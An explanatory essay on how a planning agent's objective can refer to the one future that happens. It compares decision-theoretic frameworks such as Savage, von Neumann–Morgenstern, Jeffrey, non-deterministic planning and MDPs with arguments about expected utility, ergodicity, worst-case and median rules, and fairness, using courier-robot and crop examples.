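# How to state a planning agent's objective about the future that actually happens

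## What can an agent's objective refer to, and how is an unknown future represented?

A planning agent is a person, robot or program that works out what an action might lead to before taking it. Decision theory, which studies how agents ought to choose, and automated planning, the branch of computer science that builds planners, describe the agent's situation in much the same way. The agent has several options, each of which could turn out in more than one way, and it ranks the options by some standard, its objective. After it acts, only one of the possible futures happens.

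An objective can concern the one future that actually happens, as in "this parcel arrives on time", or the whole spread of possible futures, as in "parcels sent by this route take 45 minutes on average". People switch between the two in ordinary talk, usually without harm. The designer of a planner has to write down one or the other, and the two can lead to different actions.

### Histories and policies

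A history is one complete course of events, including every state the world passes through and every action the agent takes. It is also called a run, trajectory, trace or path. The realised future is the one history that actually happens.

The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) distinguishes two records of the same events. The system trajectory lists the states and actions, whether or not the agent could perceive them. The observable history lists only what the agent observed and did. The agent can base its actions only on the observable history, but anyone who judges its performance will generally care about the system trajectory.

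A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for everything it may have observed so far, including observations that never come. Together with a model of the world, a policy π gives each history h a probability, Pr(h | π). By selecting a policy, a planner therefore selects a distribution over histories. It selects a single history only in a world without chance.

### Three kinds of objective

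A history-level objective is a score for a single history, whatever else might have happened. Boutilier and colleagues write it as a function V from histories to numbers: the agent prefers h to h′ exactly when V(h) is greater than V(h′). Since the agent cannot foresee which history will occur, it computes the expected value of each policy,

EV(π) = Σ V(h) · Pr(h | π), summed over all histories h,

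and adopts the policy with the highest figure. (Why an average should guide an agent that will live through only one history is a question of its own.)

A distribution-level objective scores the probabilities of all histories under a policy, such as by limiting an average. A tree-level objective is a condition on the branching structure of possible futures, including branches the agent will never take. An example is "a way back is always open".

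A courier robot must bring a parcel across a river. The bridge always takes 42 minutes. The ferry takes either 20 or 60 minutes with equal probability, so it averages 40.

| Objective | Bridge | Ferry | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average time | 42 minutes | 40 minutes | takes the ferry |
| This delivery arrives within 45 minutes | certain | one chance in two | takes the bridge |
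| The average is at most 45 minutes | 42, within the limit | 40, within the limit | may take either |
| The robot can turn back at any moment before delivery | yes | not while afloat | takes the bridge |

"Lowest average time" is a history-level objective, despite the word "average". If each history's score is minus its length in minutes, the ferry has the higher expected score, −40 against −42. For the deadline, a history scores 1 if the parcel arrives within 45 minutes and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is the probability that the parcel arrives on time. The scores are averaged in the same way for both objectives, and only the rule for scoring a single history differs.

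By contrast, no scores for single histories can reproduce a limit on the average time. Both routes meet the 45-minute limit, so this example uses a limit of 41 minutes. If the robot takes the ferry with probability p and the bridge otherwise, its average time is 42 − 2p minutes, which meets the limit whenever p is at least one half. If the bridge history scores b and the two ferry histories score f on average, this mixed policy is worth (1 − p)b + pf. The policies p = ½ and p = 1 both meet the limit, so they must have the same value, which forces b = f. But then p = 0, which always takes the bridge, also has that value even though it breaks the limit.

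In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of writing an objective for reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. Functions on trajectories value a policy by the expectation of f(ξ) over trajectories ξ, while functions on trajectory lotteries value it by f(L), where L is the whole distribution of trajectories it generates. The paper shows that functions on lotteries can express strictly more objectives, at least for policies that react only to the current state. They include every function on trajectories, because an expectation is itself a function of the distribution. They also include objectives that no function on trajectories can express, such as that of an agent that should make some trajectory happen with probability at least one half and is indifferent to anything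 above that. Any trajectory score that gives the agent a reason to raise the probability to one half also gives it a reason to go on to certainty. Planners do use objectives that require the whole distribution. For example, Boutilier and colleagues describe the practice of accepting any plan that reaches the goal with a probability above a set threshold.

The wording of an objective does not always show whether it scores a distribution or a single history. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose objective depends on how often they visit each state, such as a robot that should explore three rooms as evenly as possible. One can apply this objective to the expected visit frequencies under a policy, which scores the distribution, or to the frequencies within one trajectory, which scores a history. *Solving General-Utility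 Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) treats the case where a single trajectory decides the agent's score. Under a fixed policy, a trajectory's score varies from run to run, and Santos and colleagues rank policies by a risk measure of that variation. In their example, the passage to one room may damage the robot beyond repair, so a policy that tries for all three rooms sometimes scores better than one that alternates between the two safe rooms, and sometimes worse.

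Their risk measure for a cost z is ERM(z) = (1/β) ln E[exp(βz)], where E is the expectation and a larger β means more aversion to risk. If z is the courier's minutes, the bridge's value is 42 at every β. The ferry's value is near 40 when β is close to zero and passes 42 at about β = 0.01, so a more cautious robot takes the bridge. The logarithm and the division by β do not change how the policies rank, so the robot can equally minimise the average of exp(βz), which is a score for one history, even though the objective seems to be about the spread of outcomes. The 41-minute limit cannot be rewritten this way.

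The demand that the robot can turn back differs from all of these. Suppose the robot boards the ferry, crosses in 20 minutes and delivers, and the customer never cancels the order. We can't tell from the record of that run whether the demand held, because nobody tried to turn the robot back. Knowing the probability of every possible history doesn't settle it either. Imagine two bridges that each take 42 minutes to cross, one with room to turn round and one with one-way barriers. A robot that simply drives across produces the same history with probability 1 on both, but only the first bridge satisfies the demand. Subramani and colleagues prove a related limit. No objective on trajectory lotteries can rank one policy above another if the two act alike in every state they have some chance of reaching, because what the agent would have done in other states doesn't affect the distribution.

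### Acts, states and outcomes

A planner needs a description of the possibilities before it can apply any objective, and the descriptions in use keep different parts of the problem. The best known comes from a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Savage separates outcomes, which are what matters to the agent, from states, which are features of the world that the agent doesn't control and is uncertain about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state, so the courier's problem can be written as a small table.

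| | The ferry runs fast (probability ½) | The ferry runs slow (probability ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 42 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Take the ferry | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |

Each cell of the table holds an outcome, and utility is assigned to outcomes. The value of an act f is U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s), summed over the states s. Acts are the rows and states are the columns, and only the states have probabilities. A history in this scheme is one cell, an act together with a state. The table also allows comparisons within a column. The ferry is 22 minutes faster than the bridge on a fast day and 18 minutes slower on a slow day. A robot that took the ferry on a slow day can look in the same column to find the outcome it would have had on the bridge.

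These comparisons assume that the states in the columns do not depend on the act. If the robot is heavy enough to slow the boat, "the ferry runs slow" depends partly on whether the robot boards, and the modeller has to find other states, such as "the ferry would run slow with the robot aboard". The encyclopedia's example is a smoker who sorts the states by how long she will live. Because smoking shortens life, Savage's method calls for states that describe her body's propensity to react to smoke.

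An act and a state must also fix a single outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows how this can fail with an example in which a buyer declines a bet on a coin, so nobody tosses it. There may be no truth about how the coin would have landed. A scheduled ferry avoids this problem because it takes 20 or 60 minutes whether or not the robot is on it. But if a water taxi sails only when someone calls it, the cell for the taxi may have no definite entry on a day when the robot drove over the bridge. Lewis, Skyrms and Sobel, philosophers who revised the theory, put chances in such cells instead of a single outcome.

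The range of acts is a further difficulty. Savage proves that an agent whose preferences obey his axioms behaves as if it maximised U for some utility and some probability, but the proof requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Many of these assignments are acts that nobody could perform. If "a quick crossing on a day when the ferry runs fast" is an outcome, the theory must include an act that yields this outcome even on days when the ferry runs slow. The more carefully the modeller describes the outcomes, the more of these impossible acts the theory must include.

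### Lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theory leaves out the states. An option is a lottery, a set of outcomes with a probability for each. The bridge is {42 minutes: 1} and the ferry is {20 minutes: ½, 60 minutes: ½}. Each outcome, or prize, has a utility, and the value of a lottery is the sum of these utilities weighted by probability. The theory does not represent the agent's act separately from its lottery, so two acts with the same lottery are the same option.

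Preferences between gambles measure how strongly one outcome is preferred to another. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) lists an ordering of trajectories as one way to state a task, alongside a set of acceptable policies and an ordering of policies. An ordering of trajectories is not enough for the courier, because knowing that 20 minutes is better than 42, and 42 better than 60, does not settle whether to take the bridge. Von Neumann and Morgenstern would set the utility of 60 minutes at 0 and of 20 minutes at 1, then look for the probability q at which a gamble with chance q of 20 minutes and 1 − q of 60 minutes is exactly as good as 42 minutes for certain. Then u(42) = q. The ferry has an expected utility of ½, so the robot takes the bridge if q is above ½ and the ferry if q is below it. Someone who cares about each minute equally has q = (60 −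 42)/40 = 0.45. Someone who cares only about the 45-minute deadline has q = 1, because 42 minutes is as good as 20.

The simpler lottery representation leaves out how the outcomes of different options are related. Suppose a second ferry runs fast exactly on the days when the first runs slow. Both ferries are the same lottery, so a planner that represents them only as lotteries cannot record that one beats the other by 40 minutes every day. Savage's table records this in its columns. The lottery theory also takes the probabilities as given, as for dice or a well-kept timetable, whereas Savage derives them from the agent's preferences.

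The prizes in the theorem can be entire histories. Subramani and colleagues point out that, for finitely many trajectories, an agent's preferences over lotteries then take the form of an expected score on trajectories if and only if they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The 41-minute limit must therefore break an axiom. It breaks Independence, which requires that the comparison of two lotteries stay the same when the agent mixes each with the same third lottery. Under the limit, the ferry and an even mixture of ferry and bridge are equally acceptable, at 40 and 41 minutes. Mixing each of them half and half with the bridge raises the averages to 41 and 41.5, so only the first still meets the limit. Anyone who wants such a limit has to give up Independence or express the wish in some other way.

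### Propositions

In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory, states, outcomes and acts are all propositions. A proposition is a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and it is true when the actual world is in the set. This is close to the idea of a realised future. If each world is read as a whole history, "this parcel arrives within 45 minutes" is the set of histories in which it does, and wanting the proposition to be true means wanting the realised future to be in that set.

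Jeffrey's measure of desirability attaches to any proposition, at any level of detail. The desirability of p comes from the ways p₁, p₂, … in which p could be true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p).

For the courier, Des(take the ferry) is the desirability of a 20-minute ferry trip times its probability given that the robot takes the ferry, plus the same product for the 60-minute trip. If desirability is minus the number of minutes, this gives −40, the same as Savage's figure. No new states are needed here to handle the heavy robot. If its boarding raises the probability of a slow crossing to 0.6, then P(60 minutes | take the ferry) is 0.6, the ferry's desirability drops to −44, and the bridge becomes the better choice. There are also no ultimate outcomes, since "a 20-minute ferry trip" can be divided into a trip with a dry parcel and one with a wet parcel, and the formula applies again.

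Jeffrey represents the agent's own act as a proposition with a probability, as if the agent looked at itself from outside. Spohn and Levi object that an agent making a free decision should not assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing among. If they are right, P(pᵢ | p) has no meaning for an act p, because its definition divides by the probability of p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rational choice gives conditions under which Jeffrey's and Savage's formulas must agree: the acts are probabilistically independent of the states, and the chance of each outcome given an act and a state is the ordinary conditional probability. The courier's timetabled ferry meets both conditions. The formulas give different results in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice.

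Jeffrey's freedom of description also makes his theory less precise about an agent's beliefs. Savage's axioms fix a single probability function for the agent. Under the corresponding theorem for Jeffrey's theory, by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more probable.

### Possible outcomes without probabilities

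Many planners work without probabilities. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) gives the standard definition of a non-deterministic domain: a set of states, a set of actions applicable in each state, and, for every state and action, a non-empty set of states that may follow. Taking the ferry leads to {20 minutes, 60 minutes}, and the model assigns no likelihood to either outcome. The agent's action determines which set of states may follow, and it also has no probability. These planners usually have a goal that each state either satisfies or doesn't, rather than a utility function.

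*The Planning Spectrum* (2011) distinguishes strong plans, which reach the goal on every possible path, from weak plans, which reach it on at least one. If the goal is to arrive within 45 minutes, the bridge is a strong plan and the ferry is a weak one. "Lowest average time" has no meaning in this model, though a planner could still compare worst cases, which are 42 minutes for the bridge and 60 for the ferry. Often no strong plan exists. For example, a robot hand might drop an object on every attempt, so no plan can guarantee the grasp. A strong cyclic plan is a compromise in which, whatever has happened so far, some continuation still reaches the goal. Such a plan succeeds if the environment is fair, meaning that repeated attempts do not fail forever. Against an opponent who picks the worst outcome each time, only a strong plan guarantees success.

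The definition of a strong cyclic plan is a tree-level condition because it concerns what remains possible after every partial execution. Planners can write such goals in branching-time logics, and can state a requirement for a way back in the same forms. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) adds a worst-case cost for the policy that undoes an action. This cost is a number if the policy is bounded and a special symbol if it is only strong cyclic. For example, a robot has only a strong cyclic way back if its return depends on a boat that may fail to sail any number of times. Anyone who requires a way back should say whether one like this is acceptable.

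### Trees and Markov decision processes

A scenario tree shows when the agent learns things, which none of the descriptions so far does. Its root is the present, and it branches at each step on what the agent may learn next. Each branch has a probability, and each path from the root to a leaf is one history. The agent assigns a decision to each node. These decisions have no probabilities, and each may depend only on the path up to its node. Each complete path has a utility.

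Suppose a board at the quay displays whether the fast or the slow boat is running, and a detour to read it takes two minutes. The robot can now follow a policy of reading the board, then taking the ferry on fast days and the bridge on slow ones. The trip takes 22 minutes or 44, an average of 33, and always meets the 45-minute deadline. This policy is now the best one under both history-level objectives. One could add it to Savage's table as a third row with the entries 22 and 44, but would first have to work through the order of events to know that the row is available. The tree must also contain options that the robot will decline, such as leaving the boat halfway, because the demand about turning back refers to them.

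Trees grow fast because every history has its own path. A Markov decision process (MDP) merges all paths that lead to the same state. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action, a table of the probabilities of moving from any state to any other. Its central assumption is that the present state contains everything about the past that helps to predict the future. The courier's problem needs only four states: the depot, the fast boat, the slow boat and the customer's door. From the depot, "drive" leads to the door at a cost of 42. "Board" leads to either boat with probability ½ at no cost, and the ride then costs 20 on the fast boat or 60 on the slow one. The expected total cost is again 42 for driving and 40 for boarding.

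The score V of an MDP in principle applies to whole histories, but modellers nearly always build it by adding up rewards for states and costs for actions, which excludes some history-level objectives. Suppose the courier has 90 minutes to make two such ferry crossings in a row. The total is 40, 80 or 120 minutes, so only a double delay misses the deadline. A fixed penalty for each slow crossing cannot express this. One slow crossing must carry no penalty, since the courier still meets the deadline, but then two slow crossings carry no penalty either. The modeller can fix this by adding information to the state, such as the time elapsed so far. Boutilier and colleagues recommend the same for a robot that must not leave mail undelivered for more than ten minutes, and they warn that it adds states and makes the descriptions of actions clumsier. Whether an objective fits the additive form therefore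 depends partly on how the modeller has defined the states.

An MDP treats the agent's action as given. Boutilier and colleagues note that the expression for the next state given the current state and action only looks like a conditional probability, because the model contains no probability for the action. An MDP is like Savage's table in this way, and unlike Jeffrey's propositions. Actions do appear in the histories, so V can reward or penalise them. Once the agent has a policy, the actions in the histories also have probabilities, but these come from the policy rather than from the agent's forecasts about itself.

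A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds observations that may be incomplete or wrong. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a robot in the mailroom checks for mail with a sensor that reports mail with probability 0.92 when there is some and 0.05 when there is none. If the robot initially thinks mail is as likely as not, a report of "no mail" should lower its probability of mail to about 8 percent. The agent can plan by treating these beliefs as the states of a new MDP, which it observes perfectly. Its policy then depends on the sensor's reports through its beliefs. The score V still applies to the system trajectory, which includes whether mail was actually in the box, so a false report of an empty box adds nothing to the robot's score.

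## How should an agent choose when only one outcome will happen?

The courier robot has to set off before it knows which trip it will get, so it needs a rule that turns the scores of possible histories into a ranking of policies. The usual rule ranks policies by expected score, even though no ferry trip takes the average time of 40 minutes. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) defend expected utility while agreeing that only one outcome will occur and that there may be no outcome whose utility equals the average. Using the average therefore needs a justification. Some arguments for it are based on what happens over many choices, and others on consistency among an agent's preferences.

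### The long-run argument

By the law of large numbers, if a gamble with expected value μ is repeated independently, the probability that the average result lies within any fixed margin ε > 0 of μ approaches 1 as the number of repetitions grows. Suppose the robot makes the same delivery every day. On a single trip, the ferry is quicker than the bridge with probability one half. The probability that its total time is lower rises to about 0.82 over 100 trips and about 0.999 over 1,000 trips.

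A reader commenting on the blog post *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* objects that the law is about averages, while the robot's owner presumably cares about the total time, which becomes more variable as trips accumulate. The ferry still becomes more and more likely to be ahead, because its expected lead over the bridge grows faster than the standard deviation of its total. Between 100 and 10,000 trips, the standard deviation grows from 200 minutes to 2,000, while the expected lead grows from 200 minutes to 20,000.

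*Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* extends the argument to a series of different decisions. The total utility of a strategy is likely to be close to the sum of its expected utilities if the uncertainties in the decisions are independent, no single decision's stakes dominate the total, and earlier choices don't affect which decisions come later. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, describes the stronger claim that, because each decision is one of a very long sequence, theories that permit risk aversion imply the same choices as risk-neutral ones in nearly all practical cases.

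Whether a decision belongs to a series depends on where one draws its boundary. *Why Maximize Expected Value?* (Tomasik, 2007) describes a hypothetical medical team with $10,000 to spend on painkillers for an island. One drug works every time and would treat 4,900 people. A cheaper one would go to 10,000 people and work for half of them on average, with about a 2 percent chance of helping fewer than 4,900. The team then receives another $51, enough for 25 certain treatments or 51 uncertain ones. For this purchase alone, the cheaper drug has roughly a 40 percent chance of helping fewer people. Tomasik would still buy it, since the $51 is part of a budget of $10,051.

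### Choices that do not repeat

Some decisions are not part of a larger series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as examples choosing a career, a spouse and a place to live. Other decisions repeat, but their outcomes are not independent. A patient who is still ill after one course of antibiotics is more likely to stay ill after the next, because resistant bacteria may have spread.

Tomasik constructs a case with no repetition. Two million people will exist for one hour, in torment, and the only other being in the universe can press one of two buttons once. The blue button spares one person for certain. The red button has a one-in-a-million chance of sparing everybody. Red spares two people in expectation, but it will almost certainly spare nobody. Tomasik notes that if the people could vote in advance, they would all choose red, because it gives each of them one chance in a million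 instead of one in two million. The argument only works if the benefits are equal and fall on people at random. With unequal benefits, one would have to explain why each voter should maximise expected benefit, which is the original question. In the end, Tomasik accepts the expected-value rule as a basic intuition.

A longer series does not solve the problem, because the robot's thousand trips together make up one history. By the law of large numbers, this history is very likely to go well, but all thousand ferries could still be slow. Anyone who relies on the long-run argument must already assume that a high probability of a good total is a reason to act, even when the series occurs only once.

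In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson recalls a colleague who refused to bet on one coin toss, with $200 to win and $100 to lose, but offered to take 100 such bets. According to the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, a package like this has an expected gain of $5,000 and a chance of about 1 in 2,300 of losing money. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that no sane person would turn it down. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser must refuse the whole series if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might bring him to. He would refuse the last toss when he came to it, which makes the toss before it the last one, so he would refuse that too, and so on back to the first. Samuelson warns against applying the theorem when the condition about wealth fails, as it may for someone who refuses the bet today but would take it after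 winning a few thousand dollars. When the condition holds, repetition gives no new reason to accept a bet that lowers expected utility each time.

### Stakes that multiply, and ruin

The courier's minutes add up from trip to trip, but wealth often multiplies, and then the average can be a poor guide even over a very long run. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses a game adapted from Peters and Gell-Mann's *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014). An agent starts with 100 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50 percent to its wealth and tails removes 40 percent. After two tosses, the agent has 225, 90, 90 or 36 with equal probability.

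| Tosses | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of having more than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110.25 | 90 | 25% |
| 100 | about 13,150 | about 0.5 | about 14% |
| 1,000 | about 10²³ | about 10⁻²¹ | about 0.01% |

Mean wealth grows by 5 percent per toss because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A long history contains roughly as many heads as tails, so the typical history loses about 5 percent per toss. After 100 tosses, more than half of the mean comes from histories with at least 71 heads, which are only about one in 60,000. Baumann and colleagues report that a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on this game also learns to bet in a way that loses money.

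A process is ergodic if the average over time along one history equals the average over many histories at one moment. Wealth in this game is not ergodic. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) argues from such cases that expected utility is often irrelevant to a decision maker, who has no access to the infinitely many gamblers whose average wealth grows. It recommends maximising the growth rate of wealth over time. When gains and losses multiply wealth, this means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. In the coin game, the best stake under this rule is a quarter of one's wealth on each toss, which gives a median wealth of about 186 after 100 tosses.

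Doctor and colleagues reply that expected utility is not a claim about what happens over time or across a group of people. The coin game is a strong objection to maximising expected money, but a person who maximises expected utility will also refuse to stake everything if their utility is the logarithm of wealth. The objection still applies to anyone who values each unit of wealth equally. To maximise expected utility, that person would stake everything and end with almost nothing in almost every history.

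Maximizing the growth rate is no better as a universal rule. In an example from Doctor and colleagues, a person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A always divides wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving a thousandth of a cent after three rounds. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 each round, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance of multiplying it by 10⁻²⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰. B ends at $10 million with probability above 0.999, yet A has the higher average growth rate, because B's rare loss is so large that it outweighs the likely gains in the average logarithm of wealth. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, had already argued against the belief that a long sequence makes growth-rate betting close to optimal for everyone.

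Ruin raises a separate problem. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 90 points per trip by a direct route through a crowd, with a 1 percent chance per trip that somebody destroys it. A safe route earns 80. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, so a robot that scores each trip separately will go through the crowd every day until it is destroyed. If the owner instead scores the robot's whole working life, destruction forfeits all later earnings, and the safe route has the higher expected total until only 11 trips remain. Scoring whole histories does not solve the coin gambler's problem in the same way, because the mean of final wealth already scores whole histories.

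### The axiomatic argument

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from preferences between lotteries and never mentions repetition. Write L ≽ M when the agent finds L at least as good as M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the axioms as follows:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then for some probability p, M is exactly as good as {L: p, N: 1 − p}.
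- Independence: for any N and any p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if {L: p, N: 1 − p} ≽ {M: p, N: 1 − p}.

According to the HET Website's *The Early Debates*, Independence was missing from the original 1944 construction, and Jacob Marschak (1950) and Samuelson (1952) first proposed it. The theorem is that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. Only the zero and the unit of u are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale.

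The proof is short when there are finitely many histories. Let b be the best history and w the worst. By Continuity, each history x has a probability u(x) at which the gamble {b: u(x), w: 1 − u(x)} is exactly as good as x for certain. For a courier who minds every minute equally, u(42 minutes) was 0.45. By Independence, the agent can then replace each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble. For example, a van that needs 20 minutes with probability 0.4 and 42 minutes with probability 0.6 is exactly as good as a gamble between 20 and 60 minutes in which 20 has probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.67. Every lottery therefore reduces to a gamble between b and w, and Independence implies that a higher chance of b is better. The chance of b is Σ p(x)u(x), which is the expected utility.

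This derivation explains why the argument applies to a choice that comes only once. The van's expected utility of 0.67 is the chance of the best trip in a simpler gamble that the agent finds just as good as the van, not a result that anyone will experience or collect over time. An agent can compare these two gambles even if it will choose only once.

The theorem also has a weaker conclusion than the long-run argument. A robot that wants to minimise its total minutes over thousands of trips has a reason to care about the average minutes per trip. But the axioms leave u open, so by themselves they don't determine whether the robot should take the ferry or the bridge.

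The case for accepting Continuity is weaker than the case for the other axioms. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines arguments that an agent who breaks an axiom will accept a series of trades that ends in a certain loss. He finds such arguments in the literature for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but none for Continuity. An agent who breaks Continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 1 percent risk of some outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk a billion times smaller. This looks strange, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent ends up worse off. *Why you must maximize expected utility* also treats Continuity as optional in principle. In practice, people seem to obey it, for example when they drive an extra mile to save $10 and accept a slightly higher risk of death.

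### Independence and the single outcome

Independence is the most disputed axiom, but the fact that only one outcome will occur counts in its favour. In an example from *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a person may bet on heads to win $10,000 or on tails to win $100, and there is a 3 percent chance that the organiser will cancel the toss. Heads is the better bet if the toss goes ahead, and the choice makes no difference if the organiser cancels. The possibility of cancellation is therefore no reason to bet on tails, whatever would happen after a cancellation.

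Goods that a person has at the same time can affect one another's value, as a left shoe makes a right shoe worth having. The outcomes of a lottery never occur together, so none of them can change another's value in this way. Samuelson came to defend the axiom on this ground. For the same reason, it was odd to limit the courier's average time to 41 minutes. No single delivery has an average, so the limit cannot describe the future that the robot is trying to bring about. The essay makes a similar point about probabilities. A person can bring about a world in which a coin decides something, but "a 50 percent chance" is not a feature of the world that results.

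This defence is incomplete. An agent can accept that only one outcome will happen and still care about what might have happened, as people who care about fairness or regret do. It can also judge a plan as a whole while every outcome is still possible. Someone who buys a guarantee does this, since the guarantee covers many futures, most of which will not occur.

### Worst cases, medians and targets

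A grower has one field and one season, and five kinds of weather are equally likely. The table lists what she would earn from each of four crops, in thousands of pounds. She owes £50,000 at harvest.

| Crop | Weather 1 | Weather 2 | Weather 3 | Weather 4 | Weather 5 | Mean | Worst case | Chance of 50 or more | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | **40** | 0% | 40 |
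| Wheat | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 0 | **80%** | 50 |
| Maize | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 42 | 0 | 60% | **70** |
| Hops | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 300 | **68** | 10 | 20% | 10 |

Each rule leads to a different crop. The mean column gives expected utility only if every pound is worth the same to her. If her utility were the logarithm of her income, she would plant barley.

The worst-case rule ignores probabilities and every outcome better than the worst. A grower who follows it keeps to barley even if hops would bring 39 in one kind of weather and a million in the others. Samuelson observes that someone who follows the rule will refuse his colleague's favourable bets at any number of tosses, even though the chance of a loss becomes tiny as the number grows. He concedes that a person at the edge of subsistence, for whom any loss is a catastrophe, might reasonably choose this way. The rule also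 suits planning models that have no probabilities, and problems where an opponent will pick the worst outcome on purpose. A defender can add that the rule's figure is the only one in the table guaranteed for the future that actually happens, since the grower who plants barley will have 40 whatever the weather.

The median rule ignores how good or bad the outcomes are on either side of the middle. Maize would keep its median of 70 even if the grower lost her house in the two bad seasons. But the median does describe an ordinary history. At least half the probability lies on results that good or better, and an enormous prize with a negligible chance can't move it. In the coin game, it reflects what happens to nearly everybody. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) counts maximising the median among the merits of betting to maximise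 expected log wealth, while admitting that this strategy can call for extremely large bets. The median also needs only an ordering of outcomes, so the agent doesn't need to know how much better 70 is than 50.

Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance of hail, which would reduce the income from any crop to zero. Her choice makes no difference if it hails, and she faces the original table if it doesn't, so Independence requires her to keep her ranking. The means and the chances of reaching 50 all shrink by the same factor, so their rankings stay the same. The worst case becomes zero for every crop, so the worst-case rule no longer gives her a reason to prefer barley. The median of maize drops to zero while that of wheat stays at 50, so a median chooser switches to wheat because of hail that would ruin both crops. A defender of either rule has to reject Independence and say that hail matters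 because it changes the plan as a whole. This is fairly convincing for the worst-case rule, since hail removes barley's guarantee of 40, but it is harder to see what the grower gains by switching from maize to wheat.

Maximising the chance of success passes the hail test because, as with the courier's 45-minute deadline, it amounts to maximising an expected score. But it ignores how far the result falls short of the target or exceeds it. With a target of 50, an income of 49 counts the same as nothing, and 300 the same as 50. A defender can reply that these margins don't matter when the task has a real threshold, such as a debt that the lender will enforce in full. The choice then depends on the target. The rule selects barley at 40, wheat at 50, maize at 60 and hops at 100, so a grower who sets the target after seeing the table can justify any of the four.

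She could try to do without a target by comparing crops in pairs and preferring the one more likely to leave her better off. Samuelson shows that this rule can produce circular preferences. Let X be a 51 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 49 percent chance of losing 100. Let Y be no change, and let Z be a 51 percent chance of losing 1 and a 49 percent chance of gaining 100. X probably beats Y, and Y probably beats Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X unless X gains 1 and Z loses 1, so it does better with probability 0.74.

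## Can an objective about one future capture what people care about in the others?

People's judgements about a result often depend on what else could have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, describe a patient who dies because a hospital gave its only kidney to someone with an equal claim. They expect most people to find this less bad if the hospital held a fair lottery, since the patient then had a chance. They also describe someone who turns down a secure job for a more exciting one and then loses it. Being out of work may be worse for this person because of the job they could have had. A history-level objective scores each history regardless of what else might have happened, so it isn't obvious that it can account for either judgement.

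### An average cannot exceed its largest term

Suppose a lottery L gives history x with probability p and history y with probability 1 − p, and x is at least as good as y. Then

EU(L) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y) = u(x) − (1 − p)·(u(x) − u(y)) ≤ u(x),

because the amount subtracted from u(x) is never negative. The same is true of lotteries with more outcomes. Replacing every utility in the sum by the largest one can't lower the sum, and the result is then simply the largest utility, since the probabilities add up to 1. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its outcomes. If all the outcomes are equally good, the lottery is exactly as good as each of them.

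### Fair chances

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used an example of this kind against John Harsanyi. Harsanyi had argued in 1955 that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if individuals and society all obey the expected-utility axioms and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. In Diamond's example, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both citizens a chance.

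If the government assigns a utility of 1 to either citizen's having the good, the toss is worth ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1, the same as giving the good away outright. If the first citizen would benefit slightly more, so that the utilities are 1.05 and 1, the toss is worth 1.025 and the government should give that citizen the good. No pair of utilities makes the toss better than both outright gifts, however much the government cares about fairness.

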